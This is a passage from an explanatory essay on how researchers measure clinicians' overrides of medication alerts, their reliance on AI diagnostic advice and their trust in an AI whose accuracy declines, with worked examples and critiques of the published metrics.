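The reweighted figure is a better estimate for all overrides, but it is less certain than you would expect from a sample of 307 because it depends mostly on 37 duplicate-drug alerts. The 95% confidence interval for those alerts is 72% to 94%. An earlier pilot on 92 randomly chosen alerts found that only 59% of overrides were appropriate. Weighting doesn't explain the difference, but it might have arisen because the researchers were still developing their criteria during the pilot. The most worrying result,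 which the overall average doesn't show, is that doctors were wrong to dismiss nearly half of the allergy alerts.

Cho and colleagues drew their cases only from prescribers with more than 20 kidney alerts, so reweighting can't correct for the absence of those with 20 or fewer. About two-thirds of the cases came from the 25 prescribers who overrode most often. The published rates imply that these 25 made about 76% of the overrides among prescribers with more than 20 alerts. Reweighting the cases to match that share barely changes the result, from 29.4% to about 29.1%, because frequent and less frequent overriders had similar scores.

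However, the 544 prescribers with 20 or fewer alerts made at least 42% of all the overrides, and the reviewers saw none of these. If all of them were inappropriate, about 17% of overrides overall would be appropriate; if all were appropriate, the figure would be about 59%. The 29.4% therefore applies to prescribers who see many kidney alerts and is only a guess for everyone else.

Reviews of AI can also use samples that don't represent the whole population. *A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care* (2025) tested a language model on the records of 277 patients, chosen from a population of 2.1 million adults to cover a wide range of complexity and risk. An error rate from such a sample wouldn't apply to the whole population without reweighting.

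### How far to trust the reviewers

Reviewers must judge whether a doctor was right to override an alert, unlike airport auditors, who know they put a knife in the bag. Researchers write down criteria to make these judgments consistent. Cho and colleagues' reviewers checked the trend in kidney function over six months, then whether evidence in the record supported the doctor's reason, then whether the doctor had already tried a substitute drug. Six clinicians revised these criteria until they agreed on more than 90% of 50 trial overrides.

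Researchers usually report agreement as kappa, which allows for the agreement that would occur by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Cho and colleagues reported 0.93, and Poly and colleagues found values from 0.79 to 0.97. Park and colleagues' reviewers reached only 0.47 on whether an alert was relevant and 0.28 on whether the doctor's response was appropriate.

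Suppose two reviewers each call 7.3% of alerts relevant. By chance alone, they would agree on 86.5% of alerts (0.073² + 0.927²), and a kappa of 0.47 would correspond to 93% agreement. Most of that agreement is about irrelevant alerts. When one reviewer calls an alert relevant, the other agrees only about half the time. Park and colleagues found that doctors dismissed 15 of 28 relevant alerts, but their panel settled its disagreements by discussion, so the result could have been quite different with another panel.

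A high kappa doesn't prove that the reviewers are right, since two people who apply the same bad rule will agree. It may also measure agreement on an easier question than the study's main one. Slight and colleagues' kappa of 0.84 measures agreement on whether doctors carried out their intended action, not on whether the 496 overrides were appropriate.

People can also disagree about which alerts are relevant. Pharmacists in Bauer and colleagues' study checked 647 alerts and found that 83% had correct content, but only 16% were both correct and relevant to the patient. For example, they counted a correct warning that two drugs can raise potassium as irrelevant if the patient's potassium was normal. Someone who thinks the warning is meant to make doctors keep checking potassium might disagree, and would then judge more overrides inappropriate.

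What reviewers know can also influence their judgments. Cho and colleagues' reviewers knew they might be judging frequent overriders, though they didn't know anyone's override rate. Hindsight is another risk. Most of the overrides they accepted involved a borderline kidney reading or a temporary dip in kidney function. A later reading can show a reviewer that a dip was temporary, when the doctor might have had to guess. To judge the decision itself, reviewers should see only what was in the record when the alert appeared, and ideally not how the doctor responded.

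Scoring overrides by what happened to the patient would avoid some of these disputes, but a careless override usually does no harm. If a drug combination injures 2% of patients, scoring by outcome alone would count 98% of careless overrides as appropriate. AHRQ PSNet's *Evaluation of medication-related clinical decision support alert overrides* (2017), a summary on a US government patient-safety site, describes a study of more than 47,000 overridden alerts in intensive care that identified only seven adverse drug events.

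Outcomes are more useful for checking reviewers' judgements across many cases. According to the trade publication HealthLeaders, Wong and colleagues studied 2,448 overridden alerts in intensive care and found that 81.6% of the overrides were appropriate. HealthLeaders and the malpractice insurer CRICO both report that the inappropriate overrides were six times as likely as the appropriate ones to be associated with potential or definite adverse drug events. This suggests that reviewers can recognise dangerous overrides, but the count includes potential events, and judging whether an override could have harmed a patient is partly the same as judging whether it was appropriate.

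### Alerts from machine learning and language models

Software that learns from data can produce fewer and more relevant alerts. *Partnerships to advance patient safety and address preventable harm* describes MedAware, a machine-learning system that generated close to 100 times fewer alerts at an Israeli hospital than the hospital's rule-based software. In a study at two Boston medical centres, reviewers found 79.7% of a random sample of MedAware's alerts clinically valid. A 90% override rate would be alarming for such alerts, because even if every alert doctors accepted were valid, they would still be dismissing about seven in eight of the valid ones.

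Acceptance rates need to be interpreted as carefully as override rates. *Evaluation of Diagnostic Recommendations Embedded in Medication Alerts* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports on a year's use of MedGuard, a machine-learning system, at a Taiwanese hospital. MedGuard flagged 2.28% of prescriptions, usually because no recorded diagnosis explained the drug, and suggested diagnoses that would. Doctors accepted a suggestion for 57% of the flagged prescriptions, but nobody reviewed whether those acceptances were appropriate, and a doctor could add a suggested diagnosis just to clear the alert. The acceptance rate fell from 72% to 51% over the year. Alert fatigue might explain the fall, but so might the new departments that joined during the year, since acceptance ranged from 0% to 97% across specialties. Some of the researchers work for MedGuard's developer.

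*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of alerts from a large language model in Kenyan clinics. In the trial, 52 clinical officers (clinicians with a three-year diploma) had a tool based on OpenAI's GPT-4o, and another 51 worked without it. The tool read the officers' notes during the consultation and showed a red alert if it found a critical problem. Family physicians then reviewed 1,000 red alerts and judged 92% of the advice safe and appropriate. The officers followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The physicians considered only 28.4% of the officers' decisions justified.

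This 28.4% doesn't measure override appropriateness. The physicians found 716 decisions unjustified, but the officers had rejected the advice outright in only 232 cases, so they had followed it at least partly in at least 484 of the unjustified decisions. A simple split into accepted and overridden doesn't work well for advice that contains several recommendations, because a clinician can follow the minor ones and ignore the one that matters.

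The number of alerts can also change as clinicians learn from them. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) studied a nearly identical tool in the same clinics and found that the share of visits that started with a red alert fell from 45% to 35%. If clinicians learn to avoid obvious mistakes, the remaining alerts may be more debatable, and the override rate could rise even though care has improved.

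The trial didn't establish whether the officers' responses to the alerts affected patients' outcomes. Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the other group, which was not a significant difference. The trial had more than 9,000 patients, but detecting modest effects on hospital admissions or deaths would have required over 100,000.

*Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) used earlier records from the clinics to measure how often clinicians catch the AI's errors. Physicians reviewed 1,469 consultations from 2024 and found harmful AI advice in 115. Clinicians left the advice out of their final notes in 48 of these cases, a catch rate of 42%, and adopted it fully or partly in the other 67. When the clinicians' own first notes contained a risk, they used the AI's advice to reduce it only 22% of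 the time.

The physicians had trained together and scored 30 practice records, but their judgements still varied. One of them contributed 10 of the 37 cases rated as major safety concerns. A later audit found that many of the 37 were debatable, and that in most of them the AI had left something out or endorsed a mistake already in the clinician's notes. A clinician who kept that mistake counts as having adopted harmful advice, even though the patient might have received the same treatment without the AI.

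## Diagnosis in two steps: recording the doctor's answer before and after the AI's advice

Researchers can ask a clinician for one answer before the AI's advice and another after it. Comparing the two shows whether bad advice misled the clinician or only matched a mistake the clinician had already made. In *Calibrating Reliance* (AAAI conference, 2026), Cabitza, Campagner and Tontini used this design with more than 300 medical professionals. Each made a diagnosis, saw the AI's, and then gave a final one.

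Twelve radiologists judged 120 knee MRI cases, seven orthopaedic specialists looked for spinal fractures in 12 X-rays, and 21 medical professionals read 20 heart traces (ECGs). Another 274 people judged endoscopy videos in three separate tasks. The AI was mostly simulated, and its advice was right about 80% of the time, or 70% for the ECGs.

Diagnostic accuracy rose by about 2 percentage points according to the paper's abstract, but by 3.5 according to its results section. The gains ranged from 1 point on the MRI scans to 9 on the X-rays. Cabitza and colleagues nevertheless scored "appropriate reliance" at only 28% on average, and concluded that ignoring good advice was a more common mistake than following bad advice.

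### Eight possible sequences

The first answer, the advice and the final answer can each be right (1) or wrong (0), which gives eight sequences.

| Sequence | What happened | Effect on Cabitza and colleagues' score |
|---|---|---|
| 000 | Both wrong, error kept | Counts only if confidence fell |
| 001 | Both wrong, person found the right answer | Counts |
| 010 | Good advice refused | Doesn't count |
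| 011 | Good advice taken | Counts |
| 100 | Person misled by bad advice | Doesn't count |
| 101 | Bad advice resisted | Counts |
| 110 | Both right, person switched to a wrong answer | Doesn't count |
| 111 | Both right, answer kept | Counts only if confidence rose |

With N for the number of cases, and arrows for a fall or rise in confidence, the score is

appropriate reliance = (N₀₁₁ + N₁₀₁ + N₀₀₁ + N₀₀₀↓ + N₁₁₁↑) ÷ N

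Cabitza and colleagues also compare each fault with its opposite. For bad advice, they divide the odds of being misled, N₁₀₀ ÷ (N − N₁₀₀), by the odds of resisting, N₁₀₁ ÷ (N − N₁₀₁). For good advice, they divide the odds of refusing it by the odds of taking it. A ratio above 1 means the fault was more common than its opposite. They publish the logarithms of these ratios, which the table converts back to ratios.

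| Setting | Switched to the AI's answer after disagreeing | Bad advice: misled vs resisted | Good advice: refused vs taken | Appropriate reliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee MRI | 13% | 0.12 | 6.0 | 27% |
| Spinal X-ray | 44% | 0.14 | 0.27 | 39% |
| ECG | 32% | 0.22 | 1.2 | 17% |
| Endoscopy, bleeding | 30% | 0.20 | 1.5 | 30% |
| Endoscopy, inflammation | 26% | 0.18 | 2.0 | 26% |
| Endoscopy, colitis | 27% | 0.30 | 2.2 | 35% |
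| Pooled | 28% | 0.22 | 2.0 | 28% |

In all six settings, people resisted bad advice much more often than they gave in to it. They refused good advice more often than they took it in five, although the difference could be chance for the ECGs and the bleeding videos. On the X-rays they mostly took it. (The paper's text gives somewhat different pooled ratios from its table, about 0.16 and 1.75, but they point the same way.)

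The 28% is much weaker evidence of a problem. The score divides by all cases, but the AI contradicted the doctor's first answer in only 27% of them. A doctor who settled all of those disagreements correctly, but whose confidence never moved, would therefore score about 27%, which is "poor" on Cabitza and colleagues' own scale. A doctor who is already certain of a correct diagnosis can't become more confident when the AI agrees, so that case also lowers the score.

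The score is also unstable. *Under what influence* (Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues, 2026) comes from the same research group as the other paper and applies the same formula to largely the same studies. It reports 51% overall and 52% for the ECGs, for which the other paper reports 17%. Neither paper explains the difference. The other ECG figures in *Under what influence* imply that people settled a disagreement with the AI correctly in only about 13% of all cases, so most of the 52% must come from cases in which the person and the AI agreed. Differences in how the two papers handled confidence could therefore explain the gap.

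Campagner and colleagues also correct the score for luck:

corrected score = 1 − (1 − score) ÷ (1 − score expected by chance)

This gives a score of −0.05 overall and −0.59 for the MRI scans, where zero means no better than chance. But people made more correct diagnoses after seeing the advice, so the score probably measures something other than good use of advice.

### Two ratios for the disagreements

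Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, leave out the cases of agreement altogether. When a person who already has the right answer receives right advice and keeps the answer, nobody can tell whether the advice mattered. Among the cases with right advice, that leaves those in which the first answer was wrong, and the person either took the advice (011) or refused it (010). Among the cases with wrong advice, it leaves those in which the first answer was right, and the person either resisted (101) or was misled (100). This gives two ratios:

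relative AI reliance = N₀₁₁ ÷ (N₀₁₁ + N₀₁₀)

relative self-reliance = N₁₀₁ ÷ (N₁₀₁ + N₁₀₀)

Schemmer and colleagues measured these ratios in 200 laypeople who judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Without explanations, relative AI reliance was 29.6% and relative self-reliance was 71.9%. When the AI highlighted the words that led to its verdict, relative AI reliance rose to 38.9%, a borderline result (p = 0.05), and relative self-reliance hardly changed. Cabitza and colleagues don't report these ratios, but their pooled odds imply relative AI reliance of roughly a third and relative self-reliance of roughly four-fifths, so their medical professionals behaved rather like Schemmer's laypeople.

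The counts also show who gained from whom. If nobody changes an answer that the AI agrees with, then

team's right answers − AI's right answers = N₁₀₁ − N₀₁₀

team's right answers − person's right first answers = N₀₁₁ − N₁₀₀

Both differences must be positive for the team to beat both the person and the AI. Schemmer and colleagues' published condition checks only the first, and their own experiment shows why that isn't enough. People who received advice without explanations ended at 53.9% accuracy, above the advice's 50% but below the 55.5% they had scored before seeing it.

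### The same two doctors, ranked by each measure

Two imaginary doctors, Clara and David, each diagnose 100 patients. Each gets 70 right before seeing the AI's advice, and the AI gets 80 right.

| | Clara | David |
|---|---|---|
| Both right, answer kept (111) | 60 | 60 |
| Good advice taken (011) | 16 | 12 |
| Good advice refused (010) | 4 | 8 |
| Bad advice resisted (101) | 4 | 8 |
| Misled (100) | 6 | 2 |
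| Both wrong, error kept (000) | 10 | 10 |

Researchers also use three simpler measures of how much people follow advice. Agreement is the share of final answers that match the AI's. Switching is the share of initial disagreements in which the person moves to the AI's answer. Weight of advice is for numerical estimates and measures how far the person moves towards the AI:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

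With plain yes-or-no answers it is 1 for a switch and 0 for no switch, so it adds nothing to switching. Suppose, then, that the doctors estimate the probability of disease, and anything above 50% counts as a yes. Where they disagree with the AI, it says 90%. Clara usually starts at 40%, and when she switches she moves to 55%, a weight of 15/50 = 0.3. Otherwise she doesn't move. David starts at 20%. When he switches he also ends at 55%, a weight of 35/70 = 0.5, and when he keeps his answer he still moves to 41%, a weight of 0.3. (Where the AI says 10%, the same numbers apply in reverse.)

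| Measure | Clara | David |
|---|---|---|
| Final accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| Agreement | 92% | 84% |
| Switching | 73% | 47% |
| Mean weight of advice in disagreements | 0.22 | 0.39 |
| Relative AI reliance | 80% | 60% |
| Relative self-reliance | 40% | 80% |
| Cabitza and colleagues' score, confidence unchanged | 20% | 20% |

Clara follows the AI more than David does when measured by agreement and switching, but David follows it more when measured by weight of advice, because he moves further towards the AI's answer without always crossing the 50% line. Clara is better at accepting good advice, and David is better at resisting bad advice. If Clara became more confident in 40 of the 60 cases where she and the AI were both right, her score on Cabitza and colleagues' measure would rise from 20% ("poor") to 60% ("excellent"), even though none of her diagnoses would change.

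### How well could anyone have done?

A doctor who accepts advice of a kind that is right nine times out of ten is acting sensibly, but if the advice is wrong this time, relative self-reliance counts the decision as a failure. In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) argue that scores of this kind lack a statistical standard because they are based on how a decision turned out rather than on what the person could have known.

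They point out that this leads to contradictions. If a team beats the human but not the AI, the human should apparently have followed the AI more. Yet when researchers in such studies sort the errors, most are cases where people accepted wrong advice, which looks like following the AI too much. The usual scores also count all mistakes equally, even when the person and the AI were about equally likely to be right and the choice hardly mattered. The MRI setting is close to that, since the radiologists were right 79% of the time on their own and the AI 80%. A radiologist who couldn't tell good advice from bad would have lost about one percentage point by ignoring it all, but would have scored zero on relative AI reliance.

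Guo and colleagues' standard is a *rational decision-maker*, an imaginary person who sees the case, the human's first answer and the AI's advice, and knows how likely each is to be right in cases of that kind. The calculation uses four scores:

- The *baseline* (R₀) is the better of always following the human and always following the AI.
- The *benchmark* (R) is what the rational decision-maker scores by choosing case by case.
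- The *mis-reliant benchmark* (Rₘ) is what the rational decision-maker would score if forced to follow the AI in the same share of disagreements as the real person, while still picking the best cases in which to do so.
- The *behavioural score* (B) is what the real person achieved.

The gap between B and R then splits into two parts, each measured against the most that combining human and AI could have gained:

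reliance loss = (R − Rₘ) ÷ (R − R₀)

discrimination loss = (Rₘ − B) ÷ (R − R₀)

Reliance loss comes from following the AI too often or too seldom. Discrimination loss comes from following it in the wrong cases.

For Clara and David, suppose that 20 of their 30 disagreements with the AI concern sharp scans and 10 concern blurred ones. The AI is right on 18 of the sharp scans, and the doctor is right on 8 of the blurred ones. The rational decision-maker follows the AI on every sharp scan and the doctor on every blurred one. This gets 26 of the 30 disagreements right, for an accuracy of 86%, against a baseline of 80%.

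Clara follows the AI in 22 disagreements, two more than the ideal. The best possible average with 22 is 84.8%, reached by following the AI on all the sharp scans and two of the blurred ones. David follows it in 14, for which the best possible average is 81.2%.

| | Clara | David |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | 86.0% | 86.0% |
| Best possible at this doctor's rate of following | 84.8% | 81.2% |
| Actual accuracy | 80.0% | 80.0% |
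| Reliance loss | 20% | 80% |
| Discrimination loss | 80% | 20% |

Clara follows the AI about as often as she should, but in the wrong cases, so she needs help recognising when it fails. David mostly needs to follow it more, and telling him how accurate it is might be enough. The target for the two ratios should not be 100%, because even the rational decision-maker in this example scores only 90% on relative AI reliance and 80% on relative self-reliance. David's resistance to bad advice is therefore already as good as the scans allow.

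Guo and colleagues applied the method to an experiment by Bansal, Wu and colleagues, *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021). Online participants answered multiple-choice questions from the American law-school admission test with an AI that was about as accurate as they were. The teams were more accurate than either the humans or the AI alone, but explaining the AI's answers didn't improve the teams' accuracy. The explanations raised accuracy when the AI was right and lowered it when the AI was wrong, so Bansal and colleagues suspected that they made people rely on the AI too much.

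The reanalysis also found that people followed the AI more often than was ideal, but that this lowered their performance very little. Nearly all the loss in performance came from accepting advice on the wrong questions. Making people more sceptical in general would therefore have barely improved their performance. The explanations should instead have helped them see which answers to doubt.

A second reanalysis, of Lai and Tan's experiment on fake hotel reviews, found that the AI was so much better than the participants that even the rational decision-maker barely improved on always following it. Researchers can check how much improvement was possible before they blame participants for failing to improve on the AI.

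### Why the simpler ratios survive

The rational benchmark is hard to calculate. Clara and David's scans came in only two kinds, but nearly all real cases are different, and one example of each isn't enough to estimate how often the AI is right in similar cases. If the calculation treats every case as unique, the rational decision-maker in effect knows the answers in advance, like the oracle in the rater study, and the benchmark is too high. If it groups similar cases, the benchmark is too low. Guo and colleagues used the high version for their main results and report that the grouped version supported the same conclusions. Readers still have to trust the grouping, but they can recalculate the two ratios themselves from four counts.

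The losses also become erratic when the benchmark is barely above the baseline. If the gap is only half a point, a one-point shortfall becomes a loss of 200%. The method also assumes that the final answer is either the human's or the AI's, so it doesn't suit numerical estimates that fall between the two.

The ratios are also useful for oversight. Schemmer and colleagues argue that it makes a moral difference whether an AI's advice led someone to abandon a correct answer or the person would have been wrong anyway, and relative self-reliance measures the first case directly. A hospital might care about that case even when following the AI was statistically reasonable, because the patient gets a wrong diagnosis after the doctor had originally got it right. The ratios record what happened, but the benchmark is better for deciding whether to blame the person, the training or the information on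 the screen.

Campagner and colleagues criticise Guo and colleagues for ignoring whether people reject bad advice. The criticism applies to the rate at which people follow the AI, but the discrimination loss includes cases where people accept advice they should have rejected.

### When both are wrong at first

Neither ratio counts cases in which the first answer and the advice are both wrong. Clara and David each have ten of these, half of the AI's errors. David's relative self-reliance is 80%, but he corrects only 8 of the AI's 20 errors, a correction rate of 40%. Using the 80% to measure how well he catches errors would overstate it by a factor of two.

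People sometimes find the right answer in these cases. Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Take the Wheel*, recorded two-step answers at quiz tournaments in which 23 experienced players worked with AI teammates. Each team agreed on an answer, saw suggestions and explanations from two AIs, and then made a final decision. When neither the humans nor the AIs were right at first, the team still reached the right answer 5.5% of the time, which the ratios don't count.

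An AI's agreement can also do harm. Gor and colleagues found that teams rarely missed good advice (3.9%) or were misled (1.7%) overall. But when one AI repeated the team's own wrong answer, teams failed to adopt a correct suggestion 64.5% of the time. If that AI had been the only adviser, there would have been no correct suggestion, and the ratios would have excluded the case. Cabitza and colleagues' score at least tries to capture such effects by counting changes in confidence.

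### What answering first changes

A person who has just committed to a diagnosis may defend it. Schemmer and colleagues suggest that this could explain why so few of their participants switched to correct advice. Cabitza and colleagues also recorded a first answer in all six of their settings, so their conclusion that doctors ignore good advice more than they follow bad advice may not hold for doctors who see the AI's answer straight away. Some researchers ask for a first answer to make people less likely to accept bad advice, which also suggests that asking for one changes behaviour.

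Guo and colleagues found signs of this in an experiment by Fogliato and colleagues on predicting whether defendants would be re-arrested. People who answered before seeing the AI's prediction followed it at a rate closer to the ideal than those who saw it immediately, but they were slightly worse at choosing when to follow it.

Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, prefer to study people who see the advice together with the case, because many real decisions involve no separate human answer beforehand. This one-step design has a different weakness, since accuracy can rise merely because people follow the AI more. If an AI is right 70% of the time on yes-or-no questions and a person accepts 70% of its answers at random, the person is right 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% of the time. Accepting every answer would raise the person's accuracy to 70% without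 improving their judgement. Schoeffer and colleagues therefore want researchers to report accuracy and reliance separately.

Researchers can instead give some people the cases without the AI and compare the groups. Nobody then has to commit to an answer before seeing the advice, and the comparison still shows how often people would have been right alone, but it doesn't show which individuals the AI misled. Schemmer and colleagues suggest training a model on these unaided answers to predict each person's first answer, though they accept that this would also be an approximation.

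### Few cases that count

Relative self-reliance covers only the cases in which the AI is wrong and the person was right at first. The following numbers are for 1,000 patients, assuming the doctor is right 80% of the time and makes mistakes unrelated to the AI's.

| AI accuracy | Cases for relative AI reliance | Cases for relative self-reliance |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 140 | 240 |
| 80% | 160 | 160 |
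| 90% | 180 | 80 |
| 95% | 190 | 40 |
| 99% | 198 | 8 |

With the 99% AI, a doctor who resists bad advice in six of the eight cases scores 75%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 41% to 93%. The real number of cases is probably below eight, because patients who are hard for the AI are often hard for the doctor. Small studies have too few cases even with a weaker AI. The seven X-ray readers made 84 diagnoses in total, and only about 18 of those involved bad advice if the advice was wrong as often as its stated accuracy implies.

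Campagner and colleagues argue that their odds ratios are more precise than the two ratios because they use every case. The gain is an illusion. The variance of the logarithm of such an odds ratio is approximately

1/N₁₀₀ + 1/N₁₀₁ + 1/(N − N₁₀₀) + 1/(N − N₁₀₁)

For the doctor who is misled twice and resists six times, the first two terms add up to 0.667. The last two terms, which include the other 992 patients, increase the total by 0.002.

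Researchers can get more informative cases by showing more wrong advice. Schemmer and colleagues' AI was 86% accurate, but they chose reviews so that it was wrong on half of them. As with planted weapons, a ratio measured at such a high error rate may not apply to an AI that is usually right. The high error rate also makes the low relative AI reliance in their experiment seem more reasonable, because people who couldn't tell when the advice was right were better off keeping their own answers.

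### Three meanings of over-reliance

Researchers haven't settled on a measure. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments published up to 2025. Ten scored only whether people ended up following right advice and rejecting wrong advice, regardless of their first answer. Another ten used Schemmer and colleagues' approach, and two used an approach from Cabitza's group that sorts all eight sequences into helpful and harmful ones. Twenty of the 22 used a two-step design in at least part of the work, so some researchers recorded a first answer but left it out of their main score. Twenty of the experiments relied on laypeople, which makes the medical studies unusual and valuable despite their scoring problems.

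Clara's over-reliance ranges from 20% to 80% depending on the formula. She was misled six times and shared ten errors with the AI. If over-reliance means ending up with the AI's answer when the AI is wrong, her rate is 80% (16 of 20). If it means giving up a right answer for wrong advice, her rate is 60% (6 of 10). The formula in Raees and Papangelis's appendix divides the same six cases by all 30 disagreements, which gives 20%. The appendix also prints the formula for weight of advice upside down, so anyone who copies it will get the wrong numbers. If studies published how often each of the eight sequences occurred, readers could calculate whichever version they needed.

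## Heart sounds and a failing AI: does trust follow reliability?

An AI that has worked well for months can start to fail, for example because of a technical fault or a change in the patients it is used for. Physicians should then trust it less. Counting their responses to its advice doesn't show whether their trust has fallen, because the counts record their decisions and not what they believe about the AI.

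Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, define trust as the attitude that a system or person will help someone achieve their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they are vulnerable. They distinguish calibration, which is how well trust matches what the system can do, from resolution, which is how much trust changes when the system's ability changes. Poorly calibrated trust can be too high (overtrust) or too low (distrust). If a system goes from excellent to useless and a person's trust drops only from "fairly high" to "medium", their trust has poor resolution.

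People who generally trust automation can still have good resolution. Lee and See cite an experiment in which people who scored high on a test of complacency about automation caught 53% of its failures, compared with 19% for low scorers. Lee and See suggest that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to the situation, though nobody had tested this.

Trust can also match reliability by accident. *CRiDiT* (2026) describes software that tracks a user's trust and a system's reliability on a scale from 0 to 1. One participant in a legal task started with a trust of 0.66 in a system with a reliability of 0.93. When the system's reliability fell to 0.73, the participant's trust stayed the same, so the gap shrank from 0.27 to 0.07. Anyone who looked only at the gap would have thought trust had become better calibrated. At the next step, the participant's trust rose to 0.88 although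 the system hadn't improved.

### Trust, confidence and behaviour

Researchers can ask people how much they trust the AI, ask how confident they are in their own answers, or record whether they follow the advice. Lee and See treat trust as an attitude and reliance as a behaviour, because other things besides trust affect whether people rely on a system. An operator may trust a system but have no time to switch it on, or may ignore it because they are confident in their own skill.

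People's confidence in their answers is often a poor guide to whether they are right. Programmers who missed defects in an agent's code were nearly as confident as those who fixed them. *Examining human reliance on artificial intelligence in decision making* measured this with meta-d′, a relative of d′ that measures how well people's confidence separates their right answers from their wrong ones. People with AI guidance scored 0.13, barely above zero, the score at which confidence is useless as a guide. In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, clinicians were right 62.5% of the time when the AI suggested the correct diagnosis and 40% when it didn't. They felt somewhat more confident with the AI than without it (p = 0.058), but their confidence didn't vary with the AI's accuracy.

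Despite these differences, researchers often use people's agreement with an AI to measure both trust calibration and appropriate reliance, as *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026) points out. An experiment with heart sounds shows why agreement is a bad measure of trust.

### Forty recordings and a declining AI

In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) asked 30 physicians and 18 final-year medical students to classify 40 heart recordings as normal or abnormal, with advice from an AI that they knew had been 96% accurate in testing. The researchers had edited the advice so that it was right on nine of the first ten recordings, six of the second ten, five of the third ten and none of the last ten. They also paired each of the last ten sounds with a picture of a different recording,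 as an extra sign that something was badly wrong.

| | First ten recordings | Last ten recordings |
|---|---|---|
| AI advice right | 90% | 0% |
| Participants' final answers right | 81.5% | 58.3% |
| Trust in the AI (1 to 5) | 3.40 | 3.03 |
| Confidence in own answer (1 to 5) | 3.39 | 3.04 |

Participants rated their agreement with the statement "I trust the system" from 1 to 5, where 3 meant "neutral" and 4 meant "agree". On average, they were neutral about an AI that was getting every recording wrong. These ratings don't correspond to particular levels of accuracy, so nobody can tell whether 3.40 was too much or too little trust in an AI that was 90% accurate. The ratings do show poor resolution, because trust fell by 0.37 of a possible 4 points when the AI's accuracy fell by 90 percentage points.

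After the experiment, only six participants (12.5%) mentioned unprompted that the AI had become less reliable. When asked whether the system had changed, 18 (37.5%) said it had become less reliable. Two researchers interpreted these free-text answers and at first agreed only moderately (a kappa of about 0.55), so the exact percentages are a little uncertain.

Participants' agreement with the AI fell much further than their trust. All the advice on the last ten recordings was wrong and there were only two possible answers, so participants were right exactly when they rejected the advice. Their accuracy of 58% was therefore also the catch rate, and they agreed with the AI the other 42% of the time. On the first ten recordings, the accuracy figures imply that they agreed with it between 71% and 91% of the time.

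This drop doesn't prove that they relied on the AI less. If *h* is a physician's accuracy without help, *a* is the AI's accuracy, and their mistakes are unrelated, then a physician who ignores the AI completely will still agree with it by coincidence:

agreement = *h* × *a* + (1 − *h*) × (1 − *a*)

A physician who is right 75% of the time and never looks at the advice would agree with the 90%-accurate AI on 70% of recordings and with the 0%-accurate AI on 25%. Agreement would fall by 45 points even though the physician never relied on either AI.

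### Why it was hard to notice

The same formula helps explain why so few people noticed the decline. Participants never learned the right answers during the procedure, so they could judge the AI only by comparing its advice with what they heard. The imaginary physician would disagree with the AI on an average of 3 of the first ten recordings, then 4.5 of the next ten, then 5, and finally 7.5. The early changes are small enough to be chance. The last one is large, but the physician would still have to decide whether the mistakes were the AI's or their own.

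Participants seem to have doubted themselves. Those who classified each recording before seeing the advice became less confident in these first answers as the experiment went on, although the answers didn't become less accurate. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that the advertised accuracy of 96% led people to question their own judgement instead of the AI. That would have been reasonable if the AI had still been 96% accurate. In that case, the imaginary physician, disagreeing with it 7.5 times in ten, would be right only 23% of the time.

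Schlicker and colleagues also report that confidence declined faster than trust. These first-answer confidence ratings had dropped significantly by the third set of recordings, while trust had done so only by the fourth. Some of this delay may be due to how often each was measured. Participants rated their trust twice per set but their confidence on every recording, so a small drop in confidence was easier to detect.

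Everyone heard the four sets in the same order, so fatigue could have lowered confidence or accuracy. A control group whose AI stayed at 90% accuracy would have shown how much fatigue mattered. The results for the last set could reflect the wrong advice, the mismatched pictures or both, and the design can't show which. Participants had no access to a real patient or to other test results, and nearly half had no professional experience. An AI that is always wrong is also unrealistic, and on a yes-or-no task, anyone who notices can get every answer right by reversing its advice.

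A real failure may be harder to spot. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a sepsis warning system that hundreds of US hospitals adopted before anyone had evaluated it independently. In a later check of 38,455 hospital stays, the system missed two-thirds of sepsis cases, and about 88% of its alerts were false. Clinicians cannot easily estimate such rates because they see alerts one patient at a time. Schlicker and colleagues conclude that hospitals and developers should monitor reliability across many patients instead of leaving this to the physician.

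### Two standards of successful oversight

Schlicker and colleagues propose two standards for judging whether oversight succeeds. Under one, the person and AI together must do better than the AI alone. Under the other, they must do no worse than the person would without the AI.

| Recordings | AI advice right | Better than the AI alone? | No worse than unaided people? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 10 | 90% | No | No shortfall reported |
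| 11 to 20 | 60% | Yes | No |
| 21 to 30 | 50% | Yes | No |
| 31 to 40 | 0% | Yes | No |

Participants outperformed the AI only once it had become so poor that its advice made them do worse than unaided people. These comparisons use averages, and the unaided figures come only from the 24 participants who answered before seeing the advice, so small shortfalls could be due to chance.

The right standard depends on what a clinic would do instead of having physicians oversee the AI. If it would let the AI decide alone, it makes sense to ask whether the physicians improve on the AI. If physicians would work unaided, patients are better off without the AI whenever it lowers the physicians' accuracy, however many of its errors they catch.

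Each standard is also easy to meet in some conditions. A physician who gets one answer in ten right beats an AI that is always wrong. A physician whose AI is better than they are can meet the second standard by accepting all its advice, which means a catch rate of zero.

### Does judging first help?

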